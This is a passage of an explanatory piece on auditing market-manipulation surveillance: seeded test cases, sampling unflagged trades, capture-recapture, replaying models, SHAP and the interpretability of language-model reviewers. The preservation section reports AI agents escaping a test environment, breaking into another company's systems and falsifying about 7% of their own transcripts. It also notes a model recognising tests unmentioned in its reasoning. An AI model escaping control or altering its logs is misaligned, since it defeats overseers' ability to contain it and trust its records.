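If the system flags 180 of 200 cases, its measured recall is 90%. Another 200 cases of the same kinds would give a slightly different result, so the auditor should also report the 95% interval, which is about 85% to 93%. This interval allows for luck but not for the auditor's choice of cases. Suppose the 200 cases were:

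| Kind of manipulation | Inserted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing through one broker | 50 | 50 |
| Wash trading | 50 | 50 |
| Marking the close | 50 | 50 |
| Spoofing through two brokers | 50 | 30 |

Recall is 60% for spoofing through two brokers, with an interval of about 46% to 72%. If 70% of real manipulation were of that kind, overall recall would be 72%, well below the interval for the whole test. The auditor should therefore report recall separately for each kind of manipulation. Even then, the test doesn't measure recall for schemes the auditor didn't think of.

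Artificial cases also lack a realistic response from the market. When a real spoofer offers 9,000 shares, other sellers lower their prices, but in the copied data their prices don't respond to the artificial orders. A simulated market can supply a response, but it is only as realistic as the behavior of the simulated traders.

An inserted case may instead be too easy to find because the insertion leaves traces, such as order sizes that real traders rarely use. An auditor can check for this by inserting harmless orders in the same way. If the system flags those too, it may be reacting to the insertion rather than the manipulation.

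### Artificial bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded tests on their security staff. The X-ray software occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. It records whether the officer spots the item and immediately shows the officer the answer.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared about 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The artificial images did measure a real ability, since officers who scored one standard deviation higher on them had nearly 50% better odds of finding a real item in the covert tests.

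Scores on the artificial images also overstated how well officers detected real items. Officers found 79% of the real items, while their average score on the artificial images rose to around 90% over the four years. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who finds 90% of the artificial items to find 90% of real ones.

Unrealistic images are one possible reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on 600 images. In about one image in six, the artificial item lay at an odd angle to the other things in the bag, which made it easier to spot. But they estimate that removing this flaw would raise the share of items officers miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

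Familiarity may matter more. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so officers could have seen the same bomb many times. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise in scores came from familiarity and how much from better detection.

Engineers who know the test cases can adjust a surveillance model's thresholds to catch them, and a model trained on data containing the cases will learn to recognise them. An auditor should therefore keep the cases secret, replace most of them after use and remove them from any training data.

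A regulator could also use the airport method to test the people who review alerts, by adding artificial cases to their queue and counting how many they wrongly close. This would be useful because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see, and in the earlier example of a national market, fewer than 1% of alerts concerned real manipulation. Comparing individual reviewers would require many artificial cases. At the airport, a moderately reliable comparison took about 100 images per officer at first and 189 by the end, when most officers scored so highly that their scores differed little.

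### Reviewing trading that raised no alert

An auditor can also look for real missed cases by reviewing a random sample of the trading that the system did not flag. If a fraction p of the unflagged trading is manipulative, the chance of finding no manipulation in n reviews is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n reviews without a missed case, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

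This is a weak guarantee when manipulation is rare. After 10,000 reviews that find no manipulation, the rate of missed cases could still be 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 among 10 million sequences. The model in the earlier example caught 90 cases a day, so if it missed 3,000, its recall would be about 3%.

To show that recall was at least 80%, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that the system missed more than about 22 cases. That would require 1.3 million reviews, none of which found manipulation. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would occupy about 220 people for a year.

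It is more efficient to concentrate on sequences that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably most common. Suppose the auditor divides 10,000 reviews equally between these and the rest:

| Score | Unflagged sequences | Reviewed | Missed cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 60 |
| Lower | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

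Each review in the top row stands for 20 sequences, so three missed cases in the sample suggest about 60 in all. A purely random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly have contained none of those 60. An auditor who ignored the weights and treated all 10,000 reviews alike would conclude from the same three cases that the system had missed 3,000.

The estimate of 60 is rough, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175. The bigger problem is the bottom row, where each review stands for 1,980 sequences, so even 5,000 reviews that find no manipulation can't rule out nearly 6,000 missed cases. A new kind of manipulation could easily get a low score because nobody built the model to recognise it. A second model with different features could help by selecting some low-scoring sequences to sample more heavily.

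When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after an American accounting scandal, all its clients needed new auditors, whether or not anybody suspected them of fraud. The result was something close to a random review. *Known unknowns* (Ashton, Burnett and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that assumed the new auditors had examined these clients closely, and estimated that 14.5% of large listed American companies engaged in accounting fraud. A regulator that replaces its surveillance software has a similar opportunity to re-examine old trading.

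### Deciding what counts as a missed case

All of this assumes that a reviewer can recognise manipulation in the sample, but the trading record doesn't contain the trader's purpose. *Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) reports that regulators who can't prove purpose sometimes only warn the trader.

Kularatnam and Stathaki suggest using a more complex algorithm to label suspicious order-book data when no expert is available. An auditor who used such an algorithm to look for missed cases would still miss any manipulation that its designers had not anticipated.

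Labelling in two stages would work better. An experienced reviewer would first decide whether the trading deserved investigation, which doesn't require knowing the trader's intent. Investigators with the legal power to demand messages and explanations would then examine the few sequences the reviewer selected. Some would remain unresolved, and the auditor should say so. If investigators confirmed three cases near the threshold and could not resolve four others, the estimate would range from 60 to 140 missed cases.

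Small labelling errors can badly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly labelled one legitimate sequence in 1,000 as manipulation, a random sample of 10,000 would produce about ten false discoveries, which would imply 10,000 missed cases in the whole market. Investigating each discovery reduces this error. If reviewers recognised only half of the manipulation they saw, finding none in 10,000 sequences would be consistent with up to 6,000 missed cases instead of 3,000. The auditor can measure how much manipulation reviewers overlook by hiding artificial cases among the sequences under review.

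### Testing the system on known cases

People discover some manipulation without the system, for example through a tip or a broker's warning. In a back-test, an auditor runs the system on the trading data from such cases and counts how many it flags. The test must exclude cases that the system discovered, since it would flag all of those, and cases that engineers used to train it.

Back-tests use real manipulation, with the market's real response. Their weakness is that the known cases are not typical. Suppose a market has 100 cases, some conspicuous and some subtle:

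| | Conspicuous | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Flagged by the system | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Known from other sources | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Known and flagged | 18 | 1 | 19 |

The system flags 19 of the 25 known cases, or 76%, but its true recall is 48%. A larger back-test would have the same bias, because conspicuous cases would still make up most of the sample.

Measured recall also depends on the mix of manipulation methods in the sample. SEBI's list in the Jane Street case included only three days of alleged marking the close. When Chen and Hybinette ranked all 455 trading days in 2023 and 2024 by Delta velocity, a day with an alleged rise and reversal came first, but the three marking-the-close days came 55th, 113th and 115th. More days like these three on the list would probably have lowered recall for most of their models.

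Tips are also a biased sample of misconduct. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi studied about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025, which led to $55.8 billion in penalties. Actions involving poor record-keeping accounted for $33.3 billion of this, and those involving manipulation for about $6 billion. They argue that employees can see and document record-keeping failures, whereas detecting manipulation usually takes trading data from several firms and exchanges.

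Their evidence is indirect, because the SEC doesn't disclose which cases began with a tip. They also work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Still, a back-test that relied on tips would probably include many cases of manipulation that a colleague knew about and very few by people who worked alone.

### Comparing what different channels find

Suppose that investigators confirm 60 cases from the system's alerts and 40 from tips and firms' reports, and that 24 cases appear on both lists. The system found 24 of the 40 cases that other people reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the others, its 60 cases are 60% of the total:

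total = 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

Together, the two channels found 76 different cases, so about 24 escaped both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in the next catch.

The calculation assumes that the system is equally likely to find a case whether or not there was a tip about it. This is doubtful if tips and the system are both more likely to catch obvious manipulation. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) mentions the same problem with cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases.

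Suppose there really are 100 cases, but the two lists share 32 of them instead of 24. The estimated total falls to 60 × 40 ÷ 32 = 75. The channels have found 68 different cases, so the auditor would conclude that only seven escaped both, when the true number is 32. The system's recall would appear to be 80% instead of 60%.

The overlap can't reveal this mistake. The system found 32 of the 40 reported cases, or 80%, but nobody knows what share it found of the cases that were never reported. All three rows below fit the same two lists perfectly:

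| Assumed recall for unreported cases | Cases that escaped both | Total | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 75 | 80% |
| 67% | 14 | 82 | 73% |
| 47% | 32 | 100 | 60% |

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. Models that fit the observed lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, and choosing between them requires an assumption that can't be tested with the lists. The paper recommends giving no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption.

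A third channel would help a little, because the auditor could measure how strongly the other two overlap among the cases it caught. The auditor would still have to assume that the same pattern held among the cases the third channel missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If the system mostly found spoofing and tips mostly concerned pump-and-dump schemes, the lists might share only 12 cases, and the estimate would rise to 200. Separate estimates for each kind of manipulation would reduce this error, though each would be based on fewer cases.

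Ashton and colleagues applied capture-recapture to British financial misconduct in general, using regulators' notices to firms and individuals. They estimate that regulators detected fewer than one offence in four, and describe their detection rates as upper bounds. They also cite an earlier estimate that authorities caught 13% to 17% of European cartels in a given year. A national surveillance system might do better or worse, but these results suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume it knows about most cases.

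### Estimating offences and detection together

Detection-controlled estimation uses the characteristics of known cases to infer how many others there are. It starts from a simple relationship:

chance of a prosecution = chance of manipulation × chance that manipulation leads to a prosecution

If prosecutors bring cases over 0.004% of closing prices, manipulators may have distorted 0.008% of prices and been prosecuted half the time, or distorted 1% and been prosecuted 0.4% of the time. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a factor that affects whether people offend but not whether they get caught, or the reverse.

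Comerton-Forde and Putniņš explain the idea with 100 imaginary people, half with a high IQ and half with a low IQ. Each half contains ten manipulators, and only the manipulators are willing to take risks. The authorities catch nine of the ten manipulators with a low IQ but only one of the ten with a high IQ, so they know of only ten of the 20.

Suppose a researcher knows that IQ affects only the chance of getting caught, and that willingness to take risks affects only the chance of offending. In the low-IQ group, nine of the ten risk-takers are known manipulators. Applying the same 90% rate to the ten high-IQ risk-takers, the researcher estimates nine manipulators there too. The estimated total is then 18, much closer to the true 20.

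The result depends on IQ having no effect on offending. If the high-IQ group contained only one manipulator, the authorities' records would look the same, and the researcher would still estimate nine.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš collected prosecutions for manipulating closing prices on four American and Canadian exchanges. They found 184 instances between 1998 and 2005, each of one share on one day, and compared them with about 1.25 million other combinations of share and day. They used a single model to estimate the probabilities that someone manipulated the price, that automated surveillance detected it, and that the authorities found out another way, such as through a complaint.

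The model separates offending from detection mainly by timing. An unusual price jump at the close, or a reversal the next morning, can attract a regulator's attention, but it happens after the manipulator has decided to trade. The model therefore uses these signs to explain only detection. To explain the decision to manipulate, it uses factors such as how many analysts follow the share and whether the day is the end of a quarter, when fund managers report their results.

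The researchers estimate that about 1.1% of closing prices were manipulated, and that for every prosecuted instance, 308 to 326 others went undetected or unprosecuted. Their model treats detection and prosecution as one step, so a case that surveillance staff caught but lawyers dropped counts as a miss. Regulators told the researchers that they don't prosecute a significant proportion of the manipulation they detect, so these figures don't measure the surveillance systems' recall. A regulator could use its internal records of alerts and investigations to separate undetected cases from those it detected but didn't prosecute.

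The estimate also rests on less evidence than 184 instances suggest, because they came from only eight legal cases. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested the model by leaving out one case at a time and predicting it from the rest, and the model did well, with an AUC of 0.90. But the test covered only prosecuted manipulation, so it can't confirm the estimate for manipulation that nobody prosecuted.

Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested a similar model on simulated data for which they knew the true rate of cheating. The model was very accurate when its formulas matched the way they had generated the data, but badly wrong when it assumed straight-line relationships and the true ones were curved.

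Some researchers prefer to state the assumed chance of detection openly and see how the answer changes as they vary it. For accounting misconduct, they assumed that the SEC discovered 30% of it on average and found that no more than 15% of firms engaged in it. They say this result depended largely on that assumption and on a limit they set on any one firm's chance of cheating.

The method remains popular for offences that are hard to observe. *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* (2021) applies it to American insider-trading prosecutions from 1996 to 2016. For a surveillance system, the method is probably most useful for deciding where to look for missed manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that manipulation was more likely at the ends of months and quarters, so an auditor could review more unflagged trading from those days.

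### A testing programme

A national regulator could afford to use all five methods. Each quarter, an auditor could insert 50 artificial cases of each of ten kinds of manipulation. About two full-time reviewers could examine 10,000 unflagged sequences a year, half of them from just below the threshold. The auditor would back-test the system on every confirmed case that came from outside the system and, once a year, compare the system's cases with those from tips and firms. Researchers could update a detection-controlled estimate every few years.

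The methods can correct one another. If the system misses a real case, the auditor can write artificial versions of it for the next quarter. If the system flags 90% of artificial cases but only half of the cases from outside, the artificial cases are probably too easy. True recall may be even lower than half, because outside cases tend to be conspicuous.

After a year, the regulator might be able to publish results like these:

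| Test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial spoofing through one broker | 45 of 50 flagged | Recall of 79% to 96% for the versions tested |
| Cases from outside | 19 of 25 flagged | Recall of 76% for cases that other people noticed |
| Reviews just below the threshold | 3 missed cases in 5,000 | About 12 to 175 missed cases per 10 million sequences |
| Reviews of lower scores | None in 5,000 | Fewer than about 6,000 missed cases per 10 million sequences |

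The regulator could not honestly combine these into a single recall figure or promise that the system catches most manipulation, but it could promise to notice when the system gets much worse at detecting a familiar scheme. If the system flagged 45 of 50 artificial cases in one quarter and 30 of 50 equally difficult ones in the next, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance. An alert that had never worked would flag none of the artificial cases, so the auditor would discover the fault within the first quarter.

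## How to audit a missed case after a crash

A regulator can use routine tests to estimate how often its system misses familiar kinds of manipulation, but after a crash an auditor has to explain what happened on a single afternoon. Suppose that after the 9% crash imagined earlier, many people suspect a trader, but the national system raised no alert about that trader. The regulator wants to know whether its system failed.

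The auditor should work in a fixed order, because some evidence disappears quickly and some findings can bias later ones. The steps are to preserve the records and software, rebuild the order books, establish whether anyone manipulated the market, rerun the system as it was at the time, and then change one part at a time to find the fault.

### Preserving the system as it was

The auditor needs both the trading records the system had on the day and the corrected records from later. The corrected records alone would hide a late feed, because the missing orders would have been added. Each record therefore needs an arrival time as well as the time of the event. The CAT's operator keeps most data for three years, but late reports can change the record much sooner.

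Besides the model, the auditor should copy the code that turns orders into features, the thresholds for each share, the list of alerts that were switched on, and the log of recent changes. The auditor also needs to know which alerts the reviewers opened, what information they had, and when and why they closed each one.

An AI incident this year shows what investigators lose when they can't query the model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, so the investigators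 could not test whether the model would have acted differently in other circumstances.

Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A regulator that uses language models to review alerts should store the models' logs where the models can't edit them.

The auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. If someone outside the regulator holds the hashes, they can detect whether the regulator later replaces a copy.

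### Rebuilding the order books

Software rebuilds an order book by starting with the orders at the opening and applying every new order, change, cancellation and trade in sequence. Auditors can check the rebuilt book against the recorded trades. If an exchange recorded a sale at $9.97 when the best bid in the rebuilt book was $9.95, an order is missing or out of sequence.

American agencies took nearly five months to investigate the 2010 crash, with much worse records than the CAT now provides. Even with the CAT, two brokers' clocks would sometimes leave the sequence of events uncertain. The auditor should then rebuild the order book both ways and rely only on conclusions that hold in both versions.

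### Establishing whether there was manipulation

The investigators who decide whether the trading was manipulative should not know what score the system gave it. If they knew the score was just below the threshold, they might read ambiguous trading as nearly manipulative. The regulator's staff also have a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, because it would mean their system had not missed a case.

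The investigators also need evidence that the system never had, such as messages, the code of trading programs and the trader's positions in other markets. Price movements are a poor substitute. When Chen and Hybinette ranked trading days by Delta velocity, the most profitable day on SEBI's list came only 28th. They also point out that public prices don't show the moves that somebody prevented.

If the investigators find a legitimate explanation, there was no missed case, but the auditor should still check that the system was working. If the investigators can't decide, the audit can continue, but it can show only why the system raised no alert, not whether it should have raised one.

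### Replaying the system

In a replay, the auditor runs the same version of the model on the data it had at the time. The result should match the original score. Chen and Hybinette replayed their autoencoder without further training, and the new scores differed from the saved ones by no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³.

Suppose instead that the original score was 0.62 and the replay gives 0.66. Some setting, record or piece of software must be different, and the auditor has to find it before testing anything else. Otherwise, if a later change appeared to raise the score by 0.04, the auditor couldn't tell whether that change had caused the increase.

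Replay is harder with models that update themselves as new data arrive. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI regulation, that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. The safest approach for an audit is to save every version that scored live trading, even if the model changes several times a day.

Language models are also hard to audit because they generate each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose a language model closed the alert on the suspect. The auditor reruns the review 100 times, and the model closes the alert in 30 of them. The original closure was partly bad luck, and the model's true rate of closing this alert is probably between 22% and 40%. A single rerun would probably have kept the alert open, making the original decision look inexplicable.

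### Telling the faults apart

The auditor can look for each possible explanation in a different place:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly closed alert | The log contains an alert that a reviewer closed |
| Missing or late data | The corrected records contain orders that the system did not have |
| Lost feature | The orders arrived, but recalculating a feature gives a different value |
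| Low score | The data and features are right, but the score is no higher than for much ordinary trading |
| High threshold | The score stands out from ordinary trading but is below the threshold |
| No manipulation | The investigators find a legitimate explanation |

A feature can be missing even when every record arrives. Chen and Hybinette's software leaves Delta velocity blank if two successive observations are less than half a minute or more than two minutes apart. This is sensible because a gap in the data would distort the rate of change. But if quotes became irregular during a crash, the feature could be blank in the minutes the auditor needs to examine.

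The system may have missed the case because it scored the suspect too low or because the alert threshold was too high. To find out which, the auditor can rerun the system on a month of ordinary trading and count the extra alerts from a threshold low enough to catch the suspect. If there would be 50 more a day, the threshold was probably too high. If there would be 50,000 more, no regulator could have used that threshold, and the fault is in the score.

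Changing one element at a time keeps the comparison fair. Chen and Hybinette decline to compare their final results with those of an earlier run because the models' design, the data cleaning and the thresholds had all changed. Some models had caught more days and others fewer, but nobody could tell which changes were responsible.

A narrower comparison, between two versions of a detector on the same day, can locate a fault. The plain autoencoder caught 19 June 2024, the day with the highest Delta velocity, but the version with a separate autoencoder for each regime missed it. The signal was strong enough to detect, so Chen and Hybinette attribute the miss to how the second version assigned minutes to regimes.

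Two faults can together cause a miss that repairing either one alone would not fix. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.70 and the case originally scored 0.62. Restoring late records raises the score to 0.66, repairing a lost feature raises it to 0.65, and doing both raises it to 0.74. An auditor who tested each repair separately would wrongly conclude that neither fault mattered. Six suspected faults have only 64 combinations, so the auditor can usually test them all.

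### A score of 0.62

Take a simpler case, in which the late records are the only fault. The suspect bought shares through broker A and placed her false orders through broker B, and some of broker B's cancellation reports arrived late. The system gave her a score of 0.62, below the threshold of 0.70. The auditor runs the model three times:

| Records | Threshold | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
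| As the system had them | 0.70 | 0.62 | No |
| With the late records restored | 0.70 | 0.74 | Yes |
| As the system had them | 0.60 | 0.62 | Yes |

The second run shows that the system would have raised an alert if the records had arrived on time, and the third shows that a lower threshold would have raised one even without those records. So "the late records caused the miss" is a fair summary only if 0.70 was a reasonable threshold.

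The score of 0.74 doesn't prove that the suspect manipulated the market, because an honest dealer might get the same score. The auditor should restore the late records for every trader who used broker B and count the new alerts. If 2,000 other traders also rise above 0.70, reviewers would have had to find the suspect among them, and in the earlier example of a national market they had time for only 500 alerts a day.

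The replay also doesn't show that an alert would have come in time. Suppose the crash began at 2:45 and the missing reports described cancellations at 2:40. With a prompt feed, the alert might have reached a reviewer at 2:41, leaving four minutes to identify the trader and call her broker. If the reports described cancellations at 2:50, the alert would have come after the crash began, even with a perfect feed.

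Hindsight can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who tries enough changes will eventually find one that lifts the score from 0.62 to above 0.70. Listing the tests before running any of them, and reporting the ones that made no difference, helps reduce this risk.

### Dividing a score among its features

The replay shows what would change the score, but people also want to know where the original 0.62 came from. SHAP, a common tool for this, divides the score among the features using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players.

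The method starts from a baseline, the average score when the model has no information about the case. It then adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. If N is the set of all n features, S is a group of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, the contribution of i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

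The sum covers every possible group S. The part with factorials is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the suspect's score depends on two features. Feature A is the number of shares she cancelled for each share she bought, and feature B is her part of all the sell orders on display. The model gives these scores:

| Features the model has | Score |
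|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.62 |

There are two orderings. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, which is 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.62, which is 0.42. The average is A's contribution:

φ_A = (0.20 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.31

B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.32 if it comes second:

φ_B = (0.10 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.21

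The baseline of 0.10 plus the two contributions gives 0.62. Separately, the features add 0.20 and 0.10, but together they add 0.52, so 0.22 of the score appears only when both are present. The formula splits that 0.22 equally between them.

Three features have only eight combinations, and Chen and Hybinette calculated all of them for 64 rows of data from each of the 41 days their autoencoder had flagged. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature. The 22 features in their American test would have about 4.2 million, so analysts usually have to approximate.

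### What the contributions leave out

A model can't normally run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of comparison cases. The choice of cases affects the explanation, even though the suspect's score stays at 0.62. If the cases come from calm days, their average score (the baseline) might be 0.10, which leaves 0.52 to divide among the features. If they come from other crashes, when everyone cancels orders, the baseline might be 0.45, which leaves only 0.17.

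More importantly for an audit, the contributions divide the score the model gave and do not account for evidence it never received. Because some of broker B's reports were late, feature A had a value of 4 when it should have been 10. SHAP correctly assigns A the larger contribution, 0.31, but that number does not show that the value was wrong. Suppose that with the late records included, the score is 0.38 with A alone and 0.74 with both features. A's contribution is then 0.41 and feature B's is 0.23. The auditor can see that A was too low only by comparing the two calculations, and the second requires the corrected records.

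The contributions can't explain the fall in the market either. They divide up a score for one trader's conduct, which is calculated without share prices. If cancellations contributed 0.31 to the score, the same trading on a quiet afternoon would have produced the same 0.31, so the figure doesn't show that cancellations were the main cause of the crash.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list further weaknesses of such methods. The explanation may not match how the model reached its result, a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. They also cite research showing that someone can manipulate a complex model so that its explanations mislead. An auditor should therefore use SHAP as a guide to which features to recalculate first.

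### The smallest change that would raise an alert

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the features that would have changed the result. For the suspect, the explanation might be that the system would have raised an alert if she had cancelled just over 8 shares for each share she bought, instead of 4.

The auditor can check this by entering the new value and running the model. If the score rises above 0.70, the statement is true of that model, however complicated its workings are. It also helps to compare the counterfactual with the corrected records, which show that her true value was 10, so the error in feature A was large enough to explain the missing alert.

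But there is usually more than one counterfactual. A larger share of the displayed sell orders might also have raised an alert, and which change is smaller depends on how the auditor compares a ratio with a percentage. Some changes are also impossible. A trader can't cancel more orders than she placed, so an auditor who raises one feature without adjusting the others may create a case that could never occur, and the model's score for that case may mean very little.

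A counterfactual accurately shows how the model responds to one change, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model produces that response. Two models that work quite differently could have the same counterfactual for this trader and different ones for the next trader.

### Explanations that a language model writes

If a language model reviews alerts, it can also write an explanation of why it closed one. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read but also the hardest to trust because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn, a reasoning model's written steps don't necessarily reflect how it reached its conclusion.

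Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced the calculations inside one of them as it worked on sums. Inc. Russia reports that the model computed a rough answer and an exact one in parallel, but described its method differently when asked. According to Anthropic, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The file on a single market alert could run to thousands of words.

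Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that, according to OpenAI, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has moved away from trying to understand them completely. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating the root causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

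*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The tool uses two copies of a language model, trained together. One describes the internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down.

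An auditor could use the same method to look for reasons that a reviewing model left out of its report. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and an auditor would have to as well.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture this way, since neurons may do something different in combination.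 Detection models for order books are probably much smaller than GPT-2 XL, so the method might work better on them.

An auditor can already test a written explanation without these tools. If the model wrote that it closed the alert because of a news story, the auditor can remove the story and rerun the review many times. If the model closes the alert just as often without it, the story was not the deciding reason.

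### The case for a simpler model

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read, such as a decision tree. An auditor can follow the suspect's trading through the tree's yes-or-no questions and see which answer led away from an alert. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, so an auditor could follow any single path through a tree with 500 branches without being able to understand the whole tree.

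The evidence is mixed on the usual objection to simple models, which is that they detect less market manipulation. In the Indian test, none of the more complex versions beat the plain autoencoder, and on Luo and colleagues' artificial records, a logistic regression beat four language models. But Lin and Yang's best results came from a fairly elaborate network, and a plain autoencoder is itself hard to interpret. These tests are too small to show how much detection a national system would lose by using a simple model.

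Neela built a readable alternative that scores each period by adding up contributions from six factors, so anyone can check why one period ranks above another. But without confirmed cases to test it on, nobody knows how often the ranking is right.

Even a small loss of accuracy adds up over a year. Suppose the market has 100 manipulative sequences a day, and a readable model has a recall of 85%, compared with 90% for a model that nobody can read. The readable model will miss five more cases a day, or about 1,260 a year. Now suppose a fault halves recall and causes about 45 extra misses a day. If readable rules let staff find one such fault 28 trading days sooner each year, they will prevent about as many misses as the lower recall adds. A regulator that regularly inserts artificial cases might find the fault just as quickly with the unreadable model, which weakens the case for giving up any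 accuracy.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a similar trade-off for banks and insurers. They suggest that developers should have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the improvement is clear and large, a supervisor could accept somewhat weaker explanations in return for safeguards, such as frequent repeatability tests by outsiders and continuous monitoring of the results. Their proposals don't cover regulators' own models, but it would be odd for regulators to hold themselves to a lower standard.

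Running both a readable model and a complex one is probably best. It costs more, but it lets the auditor compare their results after a crash. If a readable spoofing rule flagged the suspect from the same records, the system had received enough evidence, and the fault is more likely to be in the complex model or its threshold.

### Would the crash have happened anyway?

Finding the fault in the system doesn't show whether the suspect caused the crash. Replaying the market record without her false orders can't show this either, because the other recorded orders can't react to a change in the order book. Her false orders never traded, so the exchange's software would match everyone else's orders exactly as before, and the simulated market would crash at the same second whether or not she was to blame.

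The auditor therefore needs a simulated market in which programs stand in for the other traders and respond to what they see. The answer then depends on how strongly they respond. Suppose a fund sells 10,000 shares when there are bids for only 8,000 near the current price, and the market crashes. The suspect has 30,000 false shares on offer, and some dealers have withdrawn their bids because of them:

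| Shares of bids withdrawn per 1,000 false shares | Bids without the false orders | Result without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | Crash |
| 50 | 9,500 | Crash |
| 100 | 11,000 | No crash |

The simulation's result changes at about 67, so it can't settle the question if data from ordinary days only narrow the figure to between 40 and 120. These data may also be a poor guide to a crash, because dealers who ignore distant orders on a quiet morning might watch them closely when prices are falling.

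Real traders also vary in ways that nobody can predict, so the auditor should run the simulation many times. Suppose the market crashes in 900 of 1,000 runs that include the false orders. The auditor repeats each run with the same random events but without the orders, and the market still crashes in 700 of those 900. Removing the orders therefore prevented 200 of the 900 crashes, or 22%. This percentage reflects the unpredictability of traders better than a yes or no would, but it describes only the simulated traders.

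The auditor can reject some simulations by testing them on other days. For example, a simulation in which orders like Navinder Sarao's usually caused a crash would be wrong, because he placed them on hundreds of days without one. But these tests can't confirm the remaining simulations, because several could match every day without a crash and still give different results for the day of the crash.

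The result also depends on which traders are simulated. In Byrd's experiment, false orders would have had no effect without the ten traders who relied on the order book. The auditor should publish the assumptions and run several simulations built by other researchers. If removing the suspect's orders prevents the crash in nearly all of them, the suspect probably contributed to it. If the result varies between simulations, the cause remains unknown.

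### Auditing a model that nobody can explain

Most of this audit can be done without explaining how the model works. The records show which orders arrived and when, and the log shows what the reviewers did. A replay confirms that the auditor has the right version, and further runs show which changes would have produced an alert. Explaining the model could not establish whether the suspect manipulated the market or whether this caused the crash, because those questions are about people and prices. The audit would therefore be harmed more by a missing archive than by a model that no one can explain.

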